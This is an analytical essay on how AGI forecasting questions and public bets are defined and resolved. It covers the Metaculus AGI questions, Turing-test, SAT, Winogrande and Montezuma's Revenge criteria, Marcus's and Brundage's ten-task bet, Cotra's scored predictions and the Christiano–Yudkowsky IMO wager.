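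The prize had also ended before the question opened. The last contest in the traditional format took place in 2018. The 2019 edition had no judges, and there were no more after that. Anthony's wording still works because it requires a test "of the type that would win" the prize, so nobody has to award a medal.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) lacked those words, so it depended on the award itself. It opened about two years after the final contest and closed in March 2025 as "Ambiguous". Only five people had made a forecast, and their median date for the medal was July 2031.

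Since there is no contest to copy, Metaculus's administrators had to decide what type of test the criterion means. They looked at old transcripts, noticed that judges had given the chatbots Winograd schemas, and concluded that it means an adversarial test with judges who know the subject reasonably well. This seems a fair reading of the contest, and it rules out the easiest way to claim a pass, recruiting judges who don't know what to ask.

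This also makes it hard to say whether a machine has passed. Jones and Bergen's experiments were laid out much like a Loebner round, but their interrogators were students and online workers. One could reasonably say that GPT-4.5 met the criterion in 2025, based on the layout, or that no published test has met it, based on the administrators' reading.

The 2023 essay described this as the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a bot's weakness can keep probing it, whereas an exam's questions are fixed in advance. Forecasters at the time gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024, and the author found it hard to imagine how that could happen. This scepticism was justified, as the question was still open in late 2025.

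A judge can identify an ordinary commercial chatbot by a trait that has little to do with intelligence. If the judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, the chatbot will refuse in a recognisably corporate way. Most people would also refuse, or not know, but they would phrase it differently. A developer could train a model to decline like a person, but might choose not to. The question resolves only when such a system exists, so a lab's ability to build one isn't enough.

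Metaculus also ran a separate question on this part alone, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* It drew 791 forecasters, and the community's estimate was 60% after the question had closed but before it was resolved.

### Schemas, SAT papers and the ten-exam clause

The two written tests look much easier. Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, reviewed the list on February 14, 2026 and found that existing models had met most of the criteria. Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. Blockchain News lists the Atari game as the only item left.

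GPT-3 probably shouldn't be credited with meeting this criterion. The criterion asks for a "robust" version of the challenge and names Winogrande, a large collection that its makers designed to be harder to solve by spotting word patterns. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and under 80% on Winogrande. In 2023 it reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande, which is still too low. Crediting GPT-3 makes little difference to the final date, because later models are far stronger, but it shows how people can count a test as passed by its name without checking which version is required.

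GPT-4 has a better claim to passing the SAT criterion. OpenAI reported a maths score of 700 out of 800, and the criterion gives 600 as the 75th percentile in 2016. (Blockchain News describes this threshold as "approximately 75% SAT accuracy", but it means outscoring 75% of students.) However, the criterion requires the system to work from images of the exam pages, and OpenAI supplied the questions as text, adding images only where a question needed them. Current models read photographed pages without difficulty, so this requirement also affects the date of the first pass more than whether any system can pass.

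The more serious problem was a clause in the early text that required the system to have "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data", though it allowed other maths problems if they were arguably distinct from SAT questions. The clause was meant to prevent contamination, and in 2020 it was still natural to imagine researchers choosing what went into their system's training data.

Large language models made the clause almost impossible to satisfy. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, where old SAT papers are easy to find, and rarely disclose what that text includes. A model could score 800 and still fail the criterion, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had met the clause. The usual remedy is to test a model on an exam written after its training data ends, but the criterion specifies papers from about 2015 to 2020, which are older than any current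 model.

Forecasters were still citing the clause in 2024, but it was gone from the text by 2026. Metaculus may have decided that a condition nobody could verify shouldn't keep the question open indefinitely. That would be a good reason, because the clause would have produced a false no for as long as developers kept training models in the same way. But the edit changed the meaning of an open question, which Metaculus is normally reluctant to do. Anyone who had forecast a late date because of the clause lost the basis for that forecast.

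### Montezuma's Revenge

The game was meant to test whether a system could learn something new from limited experience. The 100-hour limit was demanding. At the Atari's 60 frames per second, it allowed 21.6 million frames, while researchers commonly trained their game-playing programs on 200 million, or about 926 hours.

The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, by whybyfire, argues that the weak question seemed "resolved in spirit" as early as 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. Agent57 was a DeepMind program that beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. The post says the question remained open largely because it required a unified system to learn Montezuma's Revenge. But this gives the two programs too much credit. Agent57 could not hold a conversation or sit an exam, and it needed vastly more than 100 hours of play. GPT-3 couldn't see a screen.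 Each program had a different kind of breadth, and the question requires a single system to have both.

By early 2026, models could see, talk and operate a computer, but the video game requirement was still unmet. This must be partly because few people had reason to try it. Developers report results on benchmarks that customers and rivals care about, and these rarely include a 1984 video game.

In September 2026, Joey Krug had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Montezuma's Revenge. The game paused while the model thought, and the run stopped at level 3. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a companion run in which the model finished Portal, a much newer puzzle game, using $571 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

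Whether Krug's run satisfies the criterion depends on how one reads "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". The phrase sets a limit, converted into hours, on how much of the game the system may experience. On this reading, only time that passed inside the game counts, not the time Astra spent thinking. The pausing looks like the most damaging fact if one focuses on the words "real-time", because a human player gets no time to think in mid-jump. But the programs that researchers had in mind in 2020 played on emulators that could also wait for the next move, and it would be odd to hold a language model to a stricter rule.

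The word "learn" is harder to settle. A reinforcement learning program starts with no information about the game and improves by playing it thousands of times. A language model's training data probably includes maps and walkthroughs, since the game is famous and over 40 years old. During a run, the model typically improves by keeping notes, with no change to the underlying model. We would still say that a person who read a guide first had learned the game, so it seems unfair not to say the same of a machine. But if the criterion was meant to test how a system handles something unfamiliar, a famous game no longer does that. The criterion limits hours of play but not reading, and it also allows a developer to train a model on very similar games before giving it a short time with this one.

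The first level of the game is a pyramid of 24 rooms, and a player can finish it without entering every one. Astra's reaching level 3 therefore doesn't establish that it met the criterion of "all 24 rooms", although completing two levels is a considerable achievement and probably harder than visiting the rooms that a direct route misses. Counting the rooms in a full recording would settle the question in an afternoon.

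The criterion also limits the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. It allows "just visual inputs and standard controls", so a run would not qualify if the harness also gave the model its character's position or turned a command such as "go to the ladder" into the right series of moves.

The run is strong evidence that a current model can do what the game test was meant to require. A lenient resolver could accept it, but a strict one would ask for a second run with a list of rooms to visit, which would cost little. Even a perfect run would show only that Astra passes one of the four tests. The same system would still need to pass a Loebner-type Turing test, or have its developer say that it could.

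### One system or four

Mollick's list credits different models with passing different tests, but the criterion requires a single system to pass all four. This requirement matters less than it did in 2020, when the schemas and the game belonged to separate branches of AI research. Today's best models can attempt every test on the list, and there's no reason to think a newer model would fail a test of schemas that an older one passed.

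The difficulty is now mostly record-keeping. Nobody runs Winogrande on a new model once its predecessors have done well, Turing test researchers use whichever models are available when they start, and someone like Krug uses a model released a year later. Each result may be convincing, but no single model has a complete set. A resolver could infer the missing results, and probably should for the schemas and the SAT, but the question's text requires a demonstration or a statement from the developers.

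It is also unclear how much the unified clause excludes. Suppose a developer takes one general model and trains it further only on schemas, SAT papers, chatting like a person and Montezuma's Revenge. It would pass the clause's examples, because a single network would do all four tasks without separate subsystems and could describe what it was doing in the game. It might also have become worse at everything else. Defenders of the question reply that the clause requires "a single system applicable to many problems", and that a system able to do four such different things would in practice be able to do many more. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020, but the four tests don't check whether AI systems generalise this way.

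The clause could also exclude a system that arguably should count. Many products now pass a request between several models, or call on separate tools for vision and search. Someone could call such a product "cobbled together", though a user would see one assistant that can do all of it.

### The arithmetic of passing everything

A criterion that requires a system to pass every test is met only when the system can pass the last one. If a system could pass three of the tests in 2023 and the fourth in 2026, the arrival date is 2026. The whole forecast may then depend on whichever test is most awkward to run, which may not be the one that best measures intelligence.

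Requiring a system to pass every test also lowers the probability of success more than people tend to expect. Suppose each of four tests has a 90% chance of being passed by some date. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of passing the others, the chance of passing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. With ten such tests, it would be 35%. For a 50% chance of passing four independent tests, each must have about an 84% chance of being passed.

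The effect on dates is just as large. If AI has an even chance of passing each remaining test in any two-year period, the median wait is two years for any one test and about 5.3 years for all four.

But the tests aren't independent, because a better general model helps with all of them and a long slump in AI research would delay all of them. The chance of passing every test therefore depends on whether failures tend to happen together. The table keeps the chance of passing each test at 90% and varies only how much the failures overlap.

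| How the tests are related | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|
| No two tests ever fail together | 60% |
| The tests are independent | 66% |
| There is a 5% chance that AI stalls and all four fail; otherwise they are independent | 77% |
| The tests always pass or fail together | 90% |

Positive correlation therefore raises the chance of a yes, but never above the chance of passing the least likely test. If three tests are certain to be passed and the fourth has a 40% chance, the chance of passing all four is 40%, however closely the tests are related.

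In practice, the correlation between the tests is probably high for whether AI systems can pass them and low for whether anyone runs them. Better models improve at exams, conversation and games together, but a psychologist finding money for a Turing test has no bearing on whether a hobbyist sets up an Atari emulator. As systems get stronger, there is less uncertainty about what they can do, but it remains uncertain whether anyone will run the tests. The weak question seems to have reached that stage some time ago.

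Forecasts on single tests give some idea of which one people expect to be passed last. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of learning, compared with 100 hours in the weak question, and has had a median of April 29, 2026. In October 2025 the median for the weak question was nearly 18 months later than that, so the game was evidently not the only test its forecasters were waiting for.

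### What the stricter question is waiting for

Barnett's long, informed Turing test is roughly comparable to the conversation test in the strict question, though the latter also includes images and audio. In October 2025, forecasters expected an AI to pass Barnett's test about four years before one met all the requirements of the strict question, for which the median forecast was June 2033. The strict question's other requirements presumably account for most of that gap.

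The most likely explanation is the requirement to assemble a model car. Language models improved very quickly on benchmarks like the knowledge and programming tests, and anyone with access to a model can run those tests. To assemble the model Ferrari, a system needs robotic hands that can handle small parts, and someone has to buy the kit and have a robot try to build it. "A sufficiently similar demonstration" also counts under the question's wording, so another fiddly assembly job could qualify.

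Because of this test, the strict question can miss some of the systems people worry about most. A system could do every job that people do at a computer, including AI research, and still leave the question open because it could not control a robot well enough. That is the right result for someone whose idea of AGI includes manual skill, but it would be a false negative, possibly lasting a long time, for someone concerned with office work or runaway AI progress.

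The strict question has changed too. The early text required an average of 90% on the knowledge test and at least 75% in every subject. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps only the average. The test covers 57 subjects, so a system could now get zero in one of them and still pass by averaging 91.6% in the rest, though that is unlikely. There is a decent argument for dropping the minimum, since even a system that knows everything can't reach 75% by answering correctly if a subject's answer key contains enough mistakes. But the minimum also did more than any other part of the test to require breadth.

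Metaculus has also had to preserve the assembly instructions for the model car. The 2026 text links to a copy of the kit maker's assembly guides archived in January 2025. The question could stay open for decades, and the company may not keep its web pages up that long.

### Do forecasters read the fine print?

Metaculus has changed the headline of the weak question at least once. The question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, but its web address still contains an older headline, which asked about the first "artificial general intelligence" system. Early copies of the criteria also defined "an artificial general intelligence" by the same sort of tests, including the Loebner medal and the Atari game. So for a time, people who cited the forecast as a date for AGI were quoting the headline correctly.

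Critics complain that many forecasters also answer the headline question without working through the criteria. If the critics are right, the median mixes people's general sense of when AGI will arrive with some forecasts of when a system will meet the criteria, such as the one involving an Atari game, and no one knows the proportion of each.

The ten-exam clause is the best evidence for this. While it was in force, it should have made it nearly impossible for any ordinary language model to qualify, yet the community's medians were only a few years away and moved when new language models came out. In a much smaller example, five people forecast the Loebner medal question even though the contest had stopped. Related forecasts also seem inconsistent. In October 2025, the 41 people who had forecast the gap between the silver Turing test and AGI on Metaculus put it at 1.33 years. Combined with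 a 60% chance of passing the silver test by 2026, that suggests AGI before the end of the decade, but the strict question's median was 2033. Different people answered these questions, and the definitions of AGI may differ, so the mismatch is only weak evidence of carelessness.

Defenders reply that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's criteria differ from its apparent meaning. Their scores depend on the criteria, so anyone who notices a clause that others have overlooked can score better by adjusting their forecast for it. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it specifically because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025.

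Changes in the median forecast give the defenders some support. The median was December 11, 2026 in December 2024 and October 17, 2027 in October 2025, so it stayed two years away through ten months of rapid progress in AI. Mollick also pointed out in February 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out. People who were simply reacting to impressive new models should have moved their dates earlier. We would expect a constant two-year wait if forecasters saw about a 29% chance each year that somebody would run the missing tests and get the result accepted.

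The forecast for the strict question moved the other way, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026. In October, half of the probability lay between October 2028 and June 2045, so the headline date leaves out a great deal of disagreement.

A careful reader may still not forecast the literal text, because a good forecaster also has to predict how the resolver will interpret the criteria and whether Metaculus will amend them. The edits to the criteria weaken the defenders' case. Forecasters who gave a late date because of the ten-exam clause were reading the criteria correctly, yet it turned out to be right to ignore the clause, even for those who had never noticed it. If platforms remove conditions that prove impractical, they bring the question closer to its headline, but they also teach forecasters that the headline is a safer guide than the criteria.

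Even if every forecaster reads the full question, the result is only a forecast of these four tests, all of which are short. A system could pass all four and still be unable to run a project for a month, which is a large part of what most jobs involve. Manifold has a market on this, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which resolves once the strict question does, according to whether the market's creator is comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Its seven traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%.

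## Listing real-world tasks: the Marcus bets

The Metaculus tests stand in for things people want AI to do. A bet can instead use those tasks directly, such as writing a program, cooking a meal or explaining a film. Nobody then has to argue that skill at Winograd schemas carries over to useful work. But real tasks rarely come with an answer key, so somebody has to judge whether the program or the meal was good enough.

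Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, took this approach in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet on whether AI would be able to do these five tasks in 2029:

- Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations.
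- Read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of questions, going beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries.
- Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

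Musk would win if AI did at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, which he thought was obvious from the word "general". Marcus based the list on one that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus.

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's stake, and that offers from other experts brought the pool to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet beside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk never replied.

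In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered a larger bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no answer. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus admitted that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that AI can do any intellectual work a human can.

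Readers of Astral Codex Ten quickly found problems with the 2022 list. One pointed out that people can't consistently write 10,000 lines of bug-free code either. Another asked how detailed the specification would be, since a one-line request and a list of 500 requirements are very different jobs. Several said that the cook would need a robot body that nobody had built, whereas developers of self-driving software could start with an ordinary car. Because the pass mark was three tasks out of five, Musk could have won without the cook, but he would have needed three of the other four.

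### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus eventually found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, they agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that Brundage would win if AI systems could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

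At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity.

They left out physical tasks such as cooking, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics.

| Task | What a stranger could check | What invites dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film without reading reviews, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Whether everything in the summary happened in the film | Knowing "when to laugh" |
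| Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions | Answers that the text settles | "Reliably"; what counts as clear to ordinary people |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as long and as good as the New York Times's obituaries, without obvious hallucinations | Whether reliable sources support each fact | "Engaging"; "obvious"; the newspaper's quality |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Hours played and puzzles solved | "Almost any"; "master the basics" |
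| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whether each cited case exists | "Cogent, persuasive"; how many briefs |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, on the same terms as in 2022 | Length, and failures on agreed tests | "Reliably"; "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | How much people contributed, if someone kept a record | "Calibre"; "little" |
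| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | The same | The same |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Whether the finding is new and correct | "Paradigm-shifting"; "calibre"; "little" |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form suitable for symbolic verification | Whether a proof checker accepts the result | "Arbitrary"; whether the formal theorem matches the published one |

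A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone and may take months. They also decide how general the successful systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree.

The judges are supposed to ask whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no one has bothered to do it, which avoids the false no that is possible with the Metaculus questions. But the judges must then decide what a system could have done. Testing all ten tasks at the full allowance would take $10 million of computing alone, over 450 times the combined stakes, so they will probably have to rely on results that other people publish.

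### Where the tasks stand

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on September 3 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, though he didn't score them individually. A news digest, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that a few days later he credited Astra with one or two of them, so his count may have changed. The odds Brundage accepted in 2024 are still the clearest statement of his view.

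Of all the tasks, AI has the strongest case for having completed the proof task, where a computer does most of the judging. Marcus and Brundage made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An AI must now convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics into formal proofs. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that someone could trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages, which the bettors left "TBA".

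AI systems can do this kind of work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal proof checkers. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof and that OpenAI had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. As of September 10, the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. Litt, who had doubted AI's mathematical ability, has changed his mind. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a paper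 worthy of a prestigious journal.

Even so, 20 out of 20 is a harsh pass mark. A system that converts 95% of suitable papers would convert all 20 only 36% of the time. Published proofs also contain gaps and errors, as an Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out in 2022, so a system may have to repair an argument before it can convert it. If a paper's theorem is false, no system can convert the proof. The judges have the discretion to replace such a paper, and sensible judges would.

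The coding task depends much more on the word "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* discusses large software projects whose results are easy to check and which don't need many new ideas. It forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on such projects even if they would take a person years or decades, but 90% of the time only on those that would take more like hours or days. "Reliably" could mean either success rate, or a stricter one, and a 10,000-line program would take a person somewhere between those lengths of time. "Bug-free" is a bigger problem, because software that people use every day has known bugs.

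Other bettors have put numbers on such words. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* tracks a bet whose conditions included a robot that could "reliably" wash and put away dishes. The robot had to break no dishes and take less than 120% of the average human time. Another condition required Tesla's self-driving software to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Those limits are arbitrary, but two people could apply them and get the same answer.

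Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support a pass on the video game task. The benchmark requires a system to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This is very close to learning a new game and solving original puzzles in it, but the task covers "almost any new video game", which includes far longer and messier ones. Cotra reports that agents using a harness built for the card-based game Slay the Spire won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. One could fairly say these agents mastered the basics, but a system with a harness built for one game is hardly general.

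Most of the tasks about films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs don't specify a sample size. The bettors never said how many briefs the judges should read, for example, and one brief with no invented cases proves little if the next has three. Marcus's count of zero is easiest to defend if every task requires near-perfect reliability, but it looks too low if the standard is a competent professional who occasionally makes mistakes. Testing on twenty new films, with a marking scheme agreed in advance, would do a lot to settle the first task at a tiny fraction of the allowed cost.

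Criteria that compare AI work with prize-winning work are the hardest to apply. A book can be of Pulitzer calibre without winning, and Nobel committees often wait decades to see which discoveries mattered, whereas the judges here will have months. The evidence on writing still favours Marcus. In August, Cotra described AI agents' writing as poor and thought that no AI could yet make a text adventure or visual novel as good as the ones she admired.

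AI has a better case on science. If OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof is correct, it is at least as notable as many prize-winning discoveries, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery and whether this one shifted a paradigm. They would also have to decide how much human involvement counts as "little", since people at least chose the problem and set up the system.

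### Using the list against claims about Astra

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and pointed to the ten tasks. Marcus had already used them to challenge a similar claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The list was useful because it was 20 months old, so Marcus couldn't have chosen the tasks to target Astra's weaknesses.

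The consultancy Forrester disagreed. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts and complains that several of Marcus's tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A commenter had said much the same under the original bet, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. The complaint about the tasks is right, since Marcus and Brundage themselves wrote that four of the ten push the limits of the most proficient humans.

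But the two men agreed only that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality, not that seven would be evidence against it. A system that failed all three prize tasks could still do most people's jobs. The list is therefore a good reason to ask Huang and Brockman for evidence, but it does much less to show that they were wrong.

### What a pass mark of eight changes

Marcus and Brundage used a k-of-n rule, under which a system must pass at least k of n tests. The Metaculus AGI questions allow no such slack. To see the difference, suppose that AI has an 80% chance of managing each of the ten tasks and that the tasks are independent. The chance of each score that would win the bet is:

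- Ten: 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%
- Nine: 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 26.8%, because any one of the ten tasks could be the failure
- Eight: 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 30.2%, because there are 45 ways to choose two failures

Brundage therefore wins 68% of the time, but would win only 11% of the time if AI had to do everything.

| Chance on each task | All ten | At least nine | At least eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
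| 70% | 3% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 11% | 38% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% | 93% |

Because the bet requires only eight of the ten tasks, AI can still meet the threshold if one task turns out to be badly worded and another is too expensive to test. A single requirement like an Atari game or a model car could not delay the result for years.

This protection is weaker when several tasks can fail for the same reason. AI can miss only two tasks, and there are three prize tasks, so AI has to complete at least one of them for Brundage to win. Suppose AI is certain to complete the other seven and has a one-in-three chance on each prize task. If the three are independent, Brundage wins 70% of the time. If the judges will either accept "calibre" without a prize in all three cases or reject it in all three, he wins only 33% of the time, even though the average chance per task is still 80%.

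The table also shows that a moderate difference in how strictly judges read words like "reliably" can greatly change Brundage's chance of winning if it applies to every task. If each task has a 90% chance of passing with a lenient panel and 70% with a strict one, his chance of winning falls from 93% to 38%. If he thought the tasks were independent and equally hard, he needed to give each about an 89% chance to justify his odds, which is very confident for a Pulitzer-calibre book.

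A bare "yes" would also hide which tasks AI had failed. An AI that could write a great novel but not a reliable program would get the same result as one that could do the reverse, though the difference would matter a great deal to employers. The panel could avoid this by publishing all ten verdicts. Partial counts are also informative before the deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, which gives a better idea of what he expected than the bet does.

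### Cotra's ten predictions

The Marcus–Brundage panel hasn't ruled on anything yet, but Cotra has already scored a similar list. In January 2026 she picked five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She scored them in August with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Area | Task at about 80% | August verdict | Task at about 20% | August verdict |
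|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet, but possible by December |
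| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest ones on sale | Probably done | Make a text adventure or visual novel to match or beat one she admires | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad prediction was easy to judge because several AI systems got perfect scores, but the one about the research paper was disputed. Cotra first thought that AI had clearly beaten it, but people objected that agents could find a proof without being able to explain it well enough to write the paper. In January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she called the prediction beaten "in spirit" but said the word "write" made it ambiguous.

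The party raised the problem that Marcus and Brundage tried to solve with their cost allowance. Every component seemed to exist, yet Cotra couldn't find an AI that had organised a party from start to finish. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but called the outcome unclear because someone willing to spend enough money and effort might manage it. Planned Obsolescence had set out two rules for such cases in January. The AI could spend about as much on computing as a human would charge for the task, and friends who understood current AI would help Cotra judge anything hard to test.

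Pokémon shows how hard it can be to define a comparison with people. Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had needed about 112,000 steps over several months to finish Pokémon Red. Cotra also argued that the fairest comparison is the amount of computation used, and that the model beats a child on this measure because a child's brain uses far more. "At least as well as" could refer to any of these measures. The Slay the Spire prediction became clearer between January and August, when the "top player" became one with 50 hours of practice. AI fell well short of both versions.

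Some visual novels on sale advertise that AI made almost everything in them, but Cotra suspected their makers had done more than type a one-paragraph prompt. She still thought a good general harness could probably produce a visual novel that met her criteria.

Some forecasters distrust this kind of scoring. The creator of a Manifold market about Marcus's 2029 predictions planned to resolve it by "general consensus", partly because they had doubts about letting people score their own predictions or having a language model do it. Cotra did both, but her scoring seems fair. She overruled Fable when it was too generous, and she published her reasons, so readers can dispute particular verdicts.

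Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She was wary of reading too much into this, since she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI than other work.

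## Borrowing an existing exam or contest

Marcus and Brundage left their judges to find suitable films, proofs and legal briefs, and to decide how good an AI's work has to be. Bettors can avoid most of this by choosing an exam for humans that somebody else already writes and marks.

The most popular choice has been the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold. The problems are new every year, so a machine finished before the contest can't have seen them.

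The IMO's organisers also set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. Afterwards, the markers, called coordinators, agree on the marks with the leaders of the national teams, and none of these people has a reason to care who wins a bet about AI. Chen (2025) describes the process from experience as a coordinator in *IMO 2024 and 2025*.

Outsiders can't easily copy this marking because the IMO doesn't publish its marking schemes. Joseph Myers pointed this out in June 2025 in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He thought that developers who wanted scores comparable with the students' should therefore have asked the contest's coordinators to mark their models' work.

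### Odds of 8% and 16%

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed for years about how abruptly AI would improve, but had trouble finding anything to bet on. In November 2021, they found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano (2022) recorded it the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

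Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal unlikely, so they staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. If an AI won gold, anyone who had trusted them equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, a gain of one "bit" of credit. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability for that outcome was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. A reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely. Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds very little.

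Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He counted Problem 6 as the hardest, except with certain mixes of topics. Yudkowsky didn't give a figure for this.

### Terms written three years later

The 2022 post took its time limits and most other conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public competition to build an AI that can win gold. The challenge also required developers to release their system as open source before the contest. The bet dropped this requirement, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could lead to a "no" result even when the technology existed.

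Manifold soon had a play-money market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This made a yes easier to get than a no, because Yudkowsky could in principle have settled the market in his own favour. In December 2024 Manifold cancelled a parallel version, in which traders could win real money, because the criteria weren't good enough.

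The traders argued mainly about dates. Yudkowsky had spoken of "technical capability existing by end of 2025", and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. When OpenAI released stronger reasoning models in the winter of 2024–25, one trader wanted to try them on the 2024 paper and count a gold-medal score as a yes, provided the models had never seen the problems. Another said this would ignore the words "built before the IMO". Christiano replied on Manifold that he agreed with the second trader and would judge only by the 2025 contest.

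He wrote out full terms more than three years after the original post. The developer had to choose its software, computers and settings before July 15, 2025. The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems and could write its proofs either in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. There was no partial credit. A company could mark its own model's work, and Christiano would accept the result if it looked defensible. A company couldn't report the best of a hundred attempts, but the terms allowed a hundred different companies to try once each.

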